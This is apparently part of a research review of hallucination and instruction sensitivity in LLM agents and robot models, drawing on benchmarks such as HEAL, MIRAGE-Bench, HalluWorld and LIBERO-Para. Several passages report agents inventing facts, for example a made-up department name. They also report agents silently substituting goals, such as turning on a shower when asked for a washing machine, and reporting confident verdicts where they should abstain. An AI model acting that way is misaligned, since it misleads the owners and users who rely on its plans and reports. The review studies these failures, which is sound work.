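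*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) nevertheless concludes from such proofs that hallucination reflects limits that no architecture, scale or optimisation can overcome. The proofs do imply that errors will always exist somewhere, but not that they are common. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, point out that an infinite set of prompts can have a probability close to zero. For example, a model that fails on every prompt longer than a trillion words fails on infinitely many prompts, but no user will ever notice. They prove that the probability of hallucination can fall as low as anyone likes, given enough good training data and some knowledge of how long prompts tend to be.

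But Suzuki and colleagues set aside cases where the training data differ from what the model meets in use, such as an unfamiliar kitchen. Neither proof shows how often a robot will invent a dishwasher there. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues, argues more simply that hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Tests are needed to show whether agents do abstain.

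### Rooms that contradict the task

Chakraborty and colleagues tested it in *HEAL* with household tasks from two simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. They gave 12 models 2,574 prompts, each containing a task and a text list of the objects in the room. The model had to state the goals that would complete the task, for example that the soap should end up inside the washing machine. The team altered ordinary prompts in four ways:

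- They added a passing mention of an absent object to the task, such as a warning not to bump into the printer in a room without one.
- They deleted an object that the task needed from the list.
- They replaced the names on the list with synonyms.
- They replaced the whole list with objects from an unrelated scene, so that nothing the task needed was there.

When needed objects are missing, the correct response is to produce no plan.

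Their main measure, CHAIR, comes from research on image captions. It is the number of invented objects divided by the total number of objects mentioned. If a plan mentions a knife, a counter, a rack and a dishwasher, and the room has no rack or dishwasher, the score is 2/4, or 50%. If a plan mentions ten objects and invents the same two, the score is 20%. The table shows CHAIR scores for five of the models in VirtualHome.

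| Invented objects, % | Unaltered | Absent object mentioned | Needed object deleted | Synonyms | Unrelated scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.7 | 25.6 | 20.4 | 17.0 | 38.5 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 22.6 | 36.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 31.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 0.6 | 22.4 | 5.7 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

The larger models mostly ignored the printer, but several still planned with missing objects when the scene contradicted the task. Because CHAIR depends on the length of the plan, Chakraborty and colleagues also measured what share of the missing objects appeared in the output. In unrelated scenes, GPT-4o mentioned 61% of them and even Gemini 2.0 Flash mentioned 20%. Rates were generally lower in BEHAVIOR, where most tasks only involve moving one thing to another place. In a VirtualHome task such as writing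 an email, the model has to supply the steps itself and may add objects that aren't there.

The list was accurate and already in text, and each prompt asked for a single answer, so the models couldn't have misread a picture or lost track of earlier steps. Either they failed to use the list, or they recognised the problem and planned anyway. The second happened in at least one answer, where the task was to pick up and stroke a cat in a room with no cat. The model wrote that there was no cat and that it couldn't fulfil the goal, then set the goal of picking up some trousers.

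That plan gets a perfect CHAIR score because it contains no invented objects. Two other plans with the same fault would also score perfectly. Asked to turn on a washing machine that wasn't there, a model turned on the shower, which could flood a bathroom. Asked to wax the dust off a vehicle, a model removed the dust from a bed and a door. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the only model that ever refused outright, and it didn't do so consistently. Other models sometimes returned an empty plan, which is safe but doesn't tell the owner what is wrong.

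*HEAL* tested models from 2024 and 2025. It examined only the goals they stated, so it doesn't show what a robot would have done with those goals. Lower-level software might have rejected "dishwasher" as an unknown name, but it would have had no reason to reject "shower".

### Ignoring what the record shows

Agents that work on computers also have trouble with impossible tasks. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang and colleagues looked for three kinds of hallucinated action: clicking missing buttons, which contradicts the current observation; using commands that nobody provided, which contradicts the instructions; and repeating finished steps, which contradicts the history.

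Such errors are hard to study because two runs of the same task soon diverge. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran agents in six existing test environments, saved the record up to a decision where a hallucination was likely, and asked every model for the next action from that same record. Another model, o4-mini, judged whether the action was faithful, hallucinated or something in between, such as continuing to search for a missing field without reporting the problem. On a sample that people had also labelled, its labels matched theirs about three-quarters of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

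In one frozen record, the agent needs a list of participants from a colleague, who first asks which department organised the meeting. The record does not contain the answer. DeepSeek's chat model replied that it was the Engineering department, and GPT-4o also made up an answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked the user.

Overall, models hallucinated on 26% to 44% of the records. Ten of the thirteen models hallucinated most often when the environment made the goal unachievable. In that situation, GPT-4o hallucinated 59% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 63%. Even on possible tasks, when an action had failed and the next observation showed it, 21% to 56% of responses assumed the action had worked. The researchers deliberately picked moments likely to cause hallucinations, so an agent's rate in ordinary use would be much lower.

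Zhang and colleagues suspect that the habit comes from training for open conversation, which encourages a model to fill gaps with something plausible. That fits the argument about grading, though neither group retrained an agent to test its explanation. The results are harder to reconcile with a strict interface explanation. The researchers kept only records that contained enough evidence for a correct decision, so a missing description can't be the cause. An advocate of that explanation could still argue that the evidence was badly presented.

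### Finding where an error began

The record of a full run doesn't mark where the agent first went wrong, and later steps may look sensible given an early mistake. An agent that saves a false belief in its notes can act on it long afterwards. In *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can trace such an error to its source. They collected 693 records from seven kinds of agent. The records averaged 7.6 steps, and 443 of them ended in a plausible but wrong answer. They took the source to be the earliest step where correcting it and letting the agent continue from there would make the final answer right. Their use of "hallucination" is broad and includes mistakes in arithmetic.

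The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the right step in 41.1% of the faulty records, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. Tool-use errors were the hardest, and five proprietary models averaged 11.6% on them. GPT-5 succeeded on 40.3% of records with up to five steps, but only 23.9% of those with eleven or more. Its overall score rose from 32.7% to 42.7% when it judged one step at a time instead of reading the whole record at once, but this used more than three times as many tokens.

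These numbers probably understate how well models do on ordinary records, because the team discarded every record on which four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed about the error. Finding the step wasn't easy for people either; the annotators at first agreed on it 78% of the time.

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) tested 14 models on real agent records with planted errors, asking whether each record contained a hallucination. The best accuracy was 72.4% in English, from GPT-5.4, and 64.6% in Chinese, from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Answering "uncertain" earned half a point, so a model that always did so would have scored 50%. Six of the 14 scored no better than that in Chinese. No model answered "uncertain" on more than 2.2% of the agent records, although some had done so on over 40% of factual texts.

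Qiu and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models on their planted errors. The models got better at finding errors of that type but worse on the records from *AgentHallu*. A developer using a second model to check an agent for hallucinations therefore can't assume that success in one test will carry over to another. Like the agent, the second model is also prone to giving a verdict when it should report uncertainty.

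### Worlds where the right answer is known

The possible causes are easier to separate if the experimenter builds the world, as Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) did in *HalluWorld*. They used the definition under which a claim is checked against a reference world. A view function sets what the model reads and in what format, and a conflict policy determines which source is right when sources disagree, such as a signpost and the model's own observation.

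Suppose an agent is looking for a configuration file. It might answer correctly when it sees the full directory listing, invent a path when it sees only part of the listing, and invent a different path when an old log contradicts what it sees. In a natural setting, these conditions may all vary together. Liu and colleagues were able to change them one at a time and mark every answer with software.

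The questions cover three kinds of world. The grid world has small rooms with doors, fires and floods, and comes with 839 questions. The chess world has 350 questions about positions made by adding 14 random legal moves to real puzzles, so that models can't rely on games they remember. The terminal world has 529 questions about the files and commands in recordings of an agent working on a Linux computer. Some questions ask for a value in the current observation, while others require remembering earlier observations, working out causes or consequences, or recognising that the evidence is insufficient. Chess has no questions of this last type because the board is always fully visible. The table gives error rates for two leading models, both using extended reasoning, which lets a model write out its working before it answers.

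| Error rate, % | Current observation | Memory | Cause and effect | Insufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, grid | 0.4 | 5.9 | 25.3 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.5, chess | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | – |
| GPT-5.5, terminal | 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 23.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, grid | 1.7 | 3.8 | 25.2 | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, chess | 22.7 | 2.1 | 48.0 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, terminal | 9.5 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 39.4 |

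GPT-5.5 almost never misread its observations and fairly rarely lost track of changes, so misreading is a poor explanation for its remaining errors, at least when the observations are text. Those errors are mostly failures to predict consequences in the grid and to admit ignorance in the terminal. *HEAL* couldn't reveal the first kind of failure, in which an agent may know exactly where everything is and still be wrong about what will happen next.

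Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse at chess, even on questions about the current board. But those questions required it to work out whether a piece was undefended or could capture another, rather than just read off a value.

The 25% error rate in the grid doesn't mean that models are generally bad at predicting consequences. GPT-5.5 was nearly perfect at predicting the effect of one or two chess moves, and chess has well-known rules. In the terminal, many of the questions ask what caused something already in the record, which needs less prediction. The grid has rules about fire and water that a model has to apply on the spot, and performance was uneven. When predicting which tiles would be passable as a room flooded, Claude Opus 4.6 made no errors and OpenAI's o3 got 43% wrong. A fixed limit on what language models can predict would probably have affected both.

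The format of the observation also affected errors, which supports the interface explanation. Liu and colleagues showed models the same grids as either a structured list of objects or a text-character drawing. Errors rose from 6.8% with the list to 13.6% with the drawing for GPT-4o, from 18.8% to 39.5% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 1.1% to 3.1% for GPT-5.5. With the drawing, every model failed one task, which required mentally rotating the scene. So builders can remove many errors by choosing a good format, though they gain less with the strongest models.

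Adding true information could also increase errors. In one level, Claude Opus 4.6 got 28.4% of the questions wrong without a notice board and 42.0% wrong with an accurate one. Models also tended to rely on written signs over what they could observe, even though the conflict policy gave priority to observation. In another level, where objects drift along a river, the models repeated outdated positions from a notice instead of working out the current ones.

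Extended reasoning had mixed effects. In chess it cut GPT-5.5's overall error rate from 48.3% to 0.3%, though the version without it had only 256 tokens for each answer. In the grid it made the Claude models better at reading but worse at cause and effect, where Opus 4.6's error rate rose from 20.1% to 25.2%. Liu and colleagues suggest that a longer chain of reasoning gives a model more chances to make up intermediate states. *HEAL* reports a similar result but barely discusses it. In unrelated scenes, 36.0% of the objects Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned were invented when it reasoned first, compared with 18.4% when it didn't.

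Reasoning helped even less with admitting ignorance. In the terminal, GPT-5.5 recognised unanswerable questions less often at most reasoning settings than with no reasoning. Length is one likely cause of the gap between the terminal and the grid, because it is harder to be sure that 60,000 characters of computer output never mention a file than to see that a small map leaves out a room. Some of the apparent errors may also be mistakes in the answer key, because GPT-5.4 wrote the terminal questions and rated whether the record supported a clear answer.

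The grid team also had models answer questions while moving through the rooms themselves. This lowered the error rate of reasoning models by up to 13.2 percentage points compared with reading a recording of the same route, mainly on questions about cause and effect and insufficient evidence. It could raise the rate on long tasks and questions about memory. Acting may therefore help an agent understand its surroundings but give it more to keep track of. The benefit to understanding would fit the training explanation.

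*HalluWorld* covers models up to GPT-5.5, and the November results from Qiu and colleagues cover models up to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of these tests includes GPT-6 Astra or other models released since the summer of 2026, which may do better.

### Feedback, checks and permission to refuse

Chakraborty and colleagues tried two kinds of feedback on three small models. One gave general guidance and had the model revise its goals, and the other named the invented objects. Naming the objects worked very well when the task mentioned an absent object in passing. Llama-3-8B's rate of invented objects fell from 25.6% to 2.3%, compared with 9.0% under general guidance. In scenes unrelated to the task, its rate fell only from 38.5% to 17.2%, and Gemma-2-9b's fell from 52.6% to 38.2%. Qwen-14B still mentioned 42% of the missing objects after the feedback, so not knowing they were missing can't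 explain its errors.

Identifying invented objects requires an accurate list of what is in the room. A simulator has a perfect list, but a real robot must rely on what its camera software detects. With a reliable list, a critic like those of Kambhampati and colleagues could reject every plan that mentions a missing dishwasher, but checking names alone would not stop the robot from turning on a shower that is on the list.

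Giving the model both an image and a text list of the scene helped modestly. Qwen-VL-7B mentioned the absent object in 31.8% of cases with only the image, 30.3% with only the list, and 24.4% with both. Two other small models improved by similar amounts. The experiment covered only prompts that mentioned an absent object in passing, so it doesn't show whether a second description would help a robot recognise an impossible task.

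Kalai and colleagues tested a more direct approach by telling the model that it could abstain and how abstaining would be scored. They gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, scoring 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. GPT-5 averaged 0.05 when the question didn't include the scoring rule and 0.18 when it did. The team then had the model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed, which raised the score to 0.30. When the question gave no scoring rule and only accuracy was measured, the same double check lowered GPT-5's result from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would discard it.

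All four models were allowed to abstain, but without the double check their average scores were negative when an error lost 3 or 9 points. Each would have done better by never answering. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Similarly, in the agent records of Qiu and colleagues, models could say "uncertain" but almost never did.

An agent can also refuse too often. A robot that turned down every request would get a perfect score in *HEAL*'s unrelated scenes but would be useless in a kitchen that does have a dishwasher. The scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues accounts for this, because a model that abstains gives up the point it could have earned. An equivalent test for robots would mix possible and impossible chores and penalise both kinds of mistake, with a larger penalty for putting knives in the wrong place than for asking the owner an unnecessary question.

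## How much the wording of an instruction changes what an agent does

Language models were sensitive to meaningless changes in a prompt before they were widely used as agents. In 2023 Sclar, Choi and colleagues measured how much a model's answers depend on the prompt's formatting. *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (Aissi, Romac and colleagues, 2024) summarises that study and several like it. In these studies, small changes to the prompt substantially changed the output, regardless of the model's size, the number of examples in the prompt or the type of instruction. So some of an agent's sensitivity to wording comes from the underlying language model. It is less clear how much training the model to act increases or reduces it.

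A ReAct prompt usually contains one or two worked examples, with lines of reasoning between the actions. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati varied the examples and the reasoning separately. They found that an agent's success depended little on the content of the reasoning and heavily on how closely the examples resembled the task. In a new environment, the person writing the prompt may not have a closely matching example to include.

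### Training on one prompt format

Aissi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train language models to act, while showing them the environment in only one format. They call the resulting weakness prompt overfitting. Let P₀, P₁ and so on be different formats for presenting the same goal and observation. Each has to preserve all the information, so that a perfect agent would earn the same reward whichever format it read. Write J(Pᵢ) for the average reward an agent earns when it reads format Pᵢ. An agent trained on Pᵢ has overfitted if there is another format Pⱼ for which

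J(Pᵢ) > J(Pⱼ)

by a statistically significant margin. Because the two formats contain the same information, only the form of the prompt can explain the difference.

They ran the test in two text games. BabyAI-Text is a small grid world where the agent reads lines such as "You see a purple box 2 steps left" and has six commands, including "turn left" and "pick up". It mainly requires exploration. TWC-Medium is a tidying game in which the agent reads a description of a room and a list of possible actions, then has to put up to three objects where they belong. That takes common sense, such as knowing where a clean mug goes. The agents read the games in five formats:

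- P₀ lists the possible actions, the goal, the observation and the inventory on separate lines.
- P₁ has the same parts in a different order.
- P₂ puts each part between opening and closing tags.
- P₃ turns everything into ordinary prose.
- P₄ renames and reorders the parts, and Aissi and colleagues kept it out of all training.

Before training, two versions of the model Flan-T5 completed at most 45% of TWC-Medium games. After training on prompt format P₀, they completed over 90% when given P₀, but roughly 30 percentage points fewer in the worst case when given P₃. Two larger models trained the same way also did best with the format used in their training.

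| Success in TWC-Medium after training on P₀, % | P₀ | P₁ | P₂ | P₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 2.7 billion parameters | 93 | 89 | 84 | 74 |
| Llama, 7 billion parameters | 90 | 72 | 75 | 79 |

In one game, an agent reading P₂ went back and forth between the same two actions four times before it made progress.

Training a model to act created some of this sensitivity. In BabyAI-Text, the 780-million-parameter Flan-T5 succeeded about 41% of the time before this training, with no detectable difference between prompt formats. Training on one format, P₀, raised its average success rate to 63%, but the rate now differed significantly between formats. The smallest model, with 78 million parameters, already had uneven success across formats before this training.

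The models' internal representations also suggest that the problem existed before training on P₀. Aissi and colleagues scored how similar a model's representations of two prompts were, with 1 meaning identical. Before training, two different situations written in the same format scored above 0.99, while the same situation written in two formats scored between 0.38 and 0.55. Training on P₀ alone hardly changed either number, so the models still grouped prompts by format rather than by situation.

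One remedy is to practise on all four formats, which evened out the results but lowered the best ones. Aissi and colleagues also tried adding a penalty, called a contrastive loss, to the training objective:

max(d_same − d_other + 1, 0)

Here d_same is the squared distance between the model's representations of one situation in two formats, and d_other is the squared distance between two different situations in one format. The penalty is zero when d_same is smaller than d_other by at least 1, so it pushes the model to group prompts by content. The agent still played only in P₀.

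On the unseen format P₄, the smallest model then succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 77% for one trained on all four formats. The other two models gained 6 and 10 points. Accuracy on questions about the number of objects in a location rose to 52%, from 13% after ordinary training on P₀. This suggests that ordinary training had taught the agent how to respond to a particular prompt but not much about the room. The penalty worked less well in BabyAI-Text, where the smallest model still performed unevenly.

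These models are small, and the newest of them, Llama 7B, dates from 2023. Later models seem less sensitive in text. Changing the format in *HalluWorld* raised GPT-5.5's error rate far less than GPT-4o-mini's. Random names did little harm to Gemini 3.1 Pro's plans, whereas misleading names had ruined the plans of Claude 3 Opus.

Sensitivity to wording also varies among models that read images and text. *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, counted how often an answer changed when the question was paraphrased.

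On one set of images, the rate ranged from 3.3% to 36.8% across models. Adjusting 0.1% of a small model's parameters made it more accurate and more consistent than a version nearly seven times its size.

Agents that write software can have the opposite problem of trusting an instruction too much. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (Vaughan, 2026) tested five coding models by giving them either a correct diagnosis of a problem or a deliberately wrong one. GPT-5-Codex solved 450 problems with either diagnosis, 68 only with the correct one, and 9 only with the wrong one. All five models showed the same pattern. The wrong diagnosis changed the meaning of the instruction, so the test doesn't measure sensitivity to wording. It does show that these models take in what an instruction says, which can't be assumed of robot models.

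### The stove and the hot plate

In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) studied two vision-language-action models, π0 and π0.5, in simulation. π0.5 succeeded 100% of the time when the instruction was "switch on the stove" but only 2% of the time when it was "switch on the hot plate". In another comparison, "fire up the stove" always worked, while "turn on the stove" worked 6% of the time.

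A hot plate is arguably a different appliance, and an unclear instruction would confuse a person too. Watts and Cui therefore dropped the eight of 23 significant sets of phrases for π0.5 in which the losing phrase could have referred to something else in the scene. But ambiguity can't explain all of the remaining cases. Changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised success by 44 points. Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered success by 19 points for π0 and 56 points for π0.5. Adding the word "purple" to an instruction about an eggplant raised success by 61 points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another.

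Watts and Cui compared 426 pairs of phrases for π0.5 without correcting for the number of comparisons, and they estimate that about 21 would have looked significant by chance. Chance can't account for a difference between 100% and 2%, but it may account for some of the smaller ones. On tasks the robot had been trained on, 44% of the pairs differed significantly and by at least 18 points. On other tasks only 5% did, which is about what chance would produce.

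To find out how much success depends on wording alone, they defined the headroom of a task t as

H(t) = max S(ℓ) − S(ℓₜ)

where S(ℓ) is the robot's success rate with instruction ℓ, ℓₜ is the benchmark's standard instruction, and the maximum is over all rewordings that keep the goal the same. If the standard instruction works 40% of the time and the best rewording works 70% of the time, the headroom is 30 points. Nobody can test every rewording, so a model proposed 16 phrases in each of three rounds, using the scores from earlier rounds to improve its suggestions.

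With standard instructions, π0 did 21 points worse on tasks that mentioned an object whose name was missing from its training instructions. With the best phrase found for each task, the gap was only 3 points. Much of the gap therefore came from unfamiliar names rather than unfamiliar objects. The comparison covers just 12 tasks, but the best phrases did equally well on object arrangements that weren't used to choose them.

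Such a search needs many trials of every phrase, but a robot's owner gets only one. Watts and Cui showed people videos of the 12 tasks and asked how they would request each one from a child, an adult and a robot. π0 succeeded 23% of the time with these requests, compared with 36% for the standard instructions. This result is more informative than many tests with generated paraphrases, which can be stilted. For example, one paraphrase in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) begins "between the plate and the ramekin there is a black bowl" and ends by giving the bowl's "new spot".

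Watts and Cui also tried deliberately convoluted instructions. On tasks π0.5 had been trained on, these cut success from 97% to 47%. On other tasks, success went from 52% to 48%, too small a change to distinguish from noise. Watts and Cui suggest that the robot responds to language only where training has taught it to. But wording still had some effect on the other tasks, where the best phrases raised success to 66%.

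### When a robot ignores the instruction

Rewording an instruction won't affect a robot that ignores it, so such a robot will appear robust to paraphrasing. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) encountered this problem when testing ten vision-language-action models (VLAs) on altered versions of LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. The study varied seven things, including the camera angle, the lighting, the robot's starting position and the instruction. Rewriting the instruction lowered success by 25 percentage points on average, the second-smallest effect of the seven. One model, OpenVLA-OFT, fell only from 97% to 82%.

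They then gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction. Its success hardly changed on one group of tasks, which involve picking up a named object, and fell by a large amount only on the group with the longest tasks. In a further test, they replaced the object in the instruction with another one in the same scene, asking for tomato sauce, for example, instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to carry out the original task.

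In LIBERO, a model can often learn what to do from the picture of the scene alone. *CoBoVLA* (Arora, Agarwal and Agrawal, 2026) cites a tiny policy that scored 95.8% on LIBERO using a table of 40 task numbers instead of language.

*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on 28 other simulated tasks. It compared π0.5 with ACT, a smaller network trained only on demonstrations of these tasks. Paraphrases lowered ACT's success by less than one percentage point, and random English words made almost no difference. Morgan and colleagues think ACT ignores its instructions. On two-armed tasks, paraphrases cut π0.5's success by 64% relative to its normal rate, removing the instruction cut it by 72%, and random words by 91%. With the normal instructions, however, ACT succeeded on 45% of two-armed attempts and π0.5 on 13%, so someone who looked only at the average score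 and the paraphrase test would choose ACT.

That could be a serious mistake in a kitchen. An owner whose robot fails on "hot plate" can try another word, but if the robot has learned to load knives whenever it sees knives and a rack, telling it to leave them alone will do nothing. A useful test therefore needs both paraphrases, which should not change the robot's behaviour, and new instructions in the same scene, which should.

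In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) tested models on LIBERO-Goal, a group of ten tasks that share one scene, by replacing the instruction for one task with the instruction for another. Every model completed the newly instructed task in at least 76% of attempts and never completed the original one. So vision-language-action models (VLAs) can follow instructions when training gives them no other way to tell tasks apart.

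A model that follows instructions can still fail when stray words are added. Both versions of the model SmolVLA passed the test with new instructions, but adding two neutral words to the instructions for picking up objects lowered one version's success by 76 points. Most other models' success barely changed. Ide and colleagues also measured the effect of stray text that users had already reported in the LIBERO-Plus benchmark itself. In 85% of its variants, settings such as "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381" appeared at the end of the instruction. Removing them raised the two SmolVLA models' success by up to 52 points, but changed the other eight models' success by no more than about 8 points. This repair didn't change the variants with rewritten instructions, which are a separate group.

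### Where the meaning gets lost

*LIBERO-Para* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests robots on 4,092 paraphrases of the LIBERO-Goal instructions. The ten LIBERO-Goal tasks share a scene, so a robot must use the instruction to know which one to do. Some paraphrases reword the action, some reword the name of the object, and most reword both. The table shows results that Yin and Zhang (2026) measured or collected in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*. The last column is for versions they redesigned.

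| Success, % | Standard instructions | Paraphrases | Paraphrases, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 72.0 | 4.5 | 49.1 |
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2 | 46.8 | 70.9 |
| X-VLA | 97.8 | 62.1 | – |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.9 | 64.7 | – |
| π0.5 | 93.0 | 73.6 | 75.6 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.8 | 76.0 | – |

Models with nearly the same score on the standard test can differ by 30 points when the instructions are paraphrased. Handling new wording is also a separate skill from handling visual changes. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), the model with the best average on LIBERO-Plus came fourth on LIBERO-Para.

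Replacing the names of objects with synonyms hurt performance the most. According to *LIBERO-Para*, in 80% to 96% of failures the robot followed the wrong path, rather than following the right one badly. Kim and colleagues conclude that the paraphrase stopped the robot from identifying the task, but Yin and Zhang argue that the language part of the model usually identifies the task correctly and the part that produces movements then mishandles the information.

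They first compared the movements a model proposed for a paraphrase with those it proposed for each of the ten standard instructions in the same situation. If the movements were unrelated to the intended task, the closest match would be the right task about 10% of the time. The actual figure was 94% for π0.5, 68% for VLA-Adapter and 52% for SmolVLA. So the movements usually still reflect the intended task to some degree, but SmolVLA's are closer to a different task in almost half of cases.

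Yin and Zhang next ran VLA-Adapter with a paraphrased instruction. Just before the last stage of the action part, they replaced the language model's output with its output for the standard instruction, and success rose from 60% to 96%. This shows only that the paraphrase causes failures by changing that output. Yin and Zhang treat it as proof that the correct information had survived the paraphrase, but the replacement supplied that information, so the robot would have improved whether or not it had survived.

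A further experiment is more convincing. The researchers used eight of the tasks to work out how paraphrasing typically shifts the language model's output, then removed that shift from the outputs for the other two tasks. Removing it adds no information about which task the robot should do, yet success rose from 55% to 90%, so the outputs must already have contained that information. The test had only 20 episodes, so the rise was from 11 successes to 18.

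The shift seems to happen partly because VLA-Adapter's language model processes the instruction together with the current camera image. Giving the language model a fixed dummy image, while the rest of the system still received the real one, raised success on paraphrased instructions from 47% to 62%.

Arora and colleagues attribute most of their robot CoBoVLA's failures to language understanding. The robot first turns an instruction into a short code, and the parts that plan and move receive only that code. It succeeded 91% of the time when the code was correct and 27% when the code was wrong. In this design, a paraphrase can hurt performance only by producing the wrong code. An ordinary VLA doesn't separate language from movement this way, so the result doesn't show where an ordinary VLA goes wrong.

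Training on robot data may also make a model lose some of what it had learned about words. Xinnuo Xu (2026), in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, tested how easily a simple classifier could read an object's properties from a model's representation of the object's name. The classifier did worse on VLAs than on the models they were built on for 11 of 12 properties, including weight and fragility. The tests didn't establish whether this loss causes VLAs to fail on paraphrased instructions.

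### Rewriting requests and training on paraphrases

If a robot responds better to some phrases than others, software can translate the owner's request into one of the better ones. Watts and Cui collected 5,453 scored combinations of task and phrase and had Claude turn them into lists of 10 to 20 rules. One rule is to keep "plate" and never replace it with "dish". Before the robot moves, a language model rewrites the request once according to the rules, without any change to the robot itself.

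On 12 tasks that hadn't contributed to the rules, this improved π0's success by 16% to 27%, depending on the type of request and the model doing the rewriting. These are relative gains from a low base. For convoluted requests, a 26% gain meant success rose from about 24.5% to 31%. Some of the benefit came from rewriting the requests at all, rather than from the rules. On natural requests generated by a model, Claude with the rules did only 5% better than Claude with a single generic instruction, a difference that could be due to chance. For π0.5, the rules raised success on trained tasks from 93.6% to 97.8% and made no difference on other tasks.

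The rules depend on the robot model, and finding them takes thousands of trials. Rewriting instructions without the learned rules lowered π0's success on the standard instructions from 36% to about 31%, though this estimate is rough because it is based on one phrase per task.

Developers can instead train the robot on paraphrases. Watts and Cui tested a version of π0 that had already been trained this way. The training had improved its success on natural requests by a relative 20%, but a single edit could still change the result by up to 61 points. Arora and colleagues trained SmolVLA on 27,222 generated paraphrases, after which it succeeded on 36.5% of a sample of episodes from LIBERO-Para. CoBoVLA succeeded on 78.5% of the same episodes after its language stage was trained on the same paraphrases. The difference suggests that it matters which part of the robot learns from the paraphrases.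 Training the language stage requires only text, so CoBoVLA needed no new robot demonstrations.

Yin and Zhang added a separate language model that reads the instruction without the image, and retrained the action part from scratch, using no paraphrases. This produced the gains in the last column of the table. Adding the second language model to VLA-Adapter while leaving the original instruction in place raised success by only half a point. The redesign helped weak models far more than π0.5, which had already learned from a large and varied dataset.

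### Sensitivity and the four explanations

Unfamiliar names do keep causing errors, as the limits explanation predicts. But π0 could handle most of the objects with unfamiliar names once it received a better phrase, so its difficulty wasn't a fixed limit on what it could do. The large differences between models of similar design also count against a limit that all language models share. The tendency to represent the same content differently when its form changes, which Aissi and colleagues found before any training to act, does seem to come from the language model.

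The interface explanation fits the evidence better. Changing only the words can turn failure into success, and the best phrases show how much a builder could gain in principle, though in practice the rules captured a modest part of that gain. The explanation also predicts that agents will be most sensitive to wording when an instruction can be read in several ways, but it doesn't readily explain why a capital letter should matter.

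The evidence for the training explanation is mixed. Aissi and colleagues rewarded their agents for results in the environment, as Silver and Sutton recommend, and the agents became more dependent on the prompt's format. Experience reduces sensitivity only if it includes many ways of asking for the same thing, or if the training objective penalises differences between them. The robots tested here learned mostly by imitating demonstrations, so their results are weak evidence about how learning from rewards would affect a VLA. Still, π0.5 and Xiaomi-Robotics-0 handle paraphrases much better than SmolVLA, and the newest text models are less sensitive than earlier ones.

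Rabanser and colleagues count coping with reworded instructions as part of reliability, and the robot results support their claim that an average score hides how well an agent does this. But the failures are often systematic. π0.5 failed on "hot plate" almost every time, so its owner could learn to say "stove" instead. Systematic failures are easier to work around than random ones, although the owner may have to learn new wording when the manufacturer updates the model.

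## What happens when the history outgrows the context window

An agent can understand an instruction and still break it an hour later. The instruction may have dropped out of the prompt, or it may still be there among hundreds of thousands of other tokens but no longer affect what the model does. The context window is a hard limit, and the scaffold has to leave out any text that doesn't fit. There is also a soft limit, a length beyond which the model uses text poorly even though it can still read it.

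### How fast a window fills

GPT-6 Astra has a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input, according to the developer page OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists a window of one million tokens for that model. Suppose the standing instructions and the task take up B tokens, and each step adds k tokens of reasoning, action and observation. With an input limit of W tokens, the number of steps that fit is

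n = (W − B) / k

If the kitchen robot's instructions take 22,000 tokens and each step adds 3,000, mostly for the camera image, GPT-6 Astra has room for 300 steps. That is easily enough to check thirty drawers, but not to do a day of housework. A web agent that adds 9,000 tokens with every page it opens has room for 100 pages.

Cost gives builders a reason to shorten the record long before it fills the context window. Every call includes the whole record, so the average prompt over those 300 steps is about 470,000 tokens long, and the model processes roughly 140 million tokens in total. At OpenAI's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, that comes to about $1,400, though OpenAI charges a separate rate for text cached from earlier calls.

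### Text the model can read but doesn't use

The idea of a soft limit goes back to *Lost in the Middle* (2023), where Nelson Liu and colleagues showed that language models often overlook information in the middle of a long input. The newest models have largely overcome this on retrieval tests. In one such test, the model must retrieve a particular passage from a long text that contains eight similar ones. OpenAI reports that on texts of 512,000 to a million tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%. On texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, Astra scored 100%.

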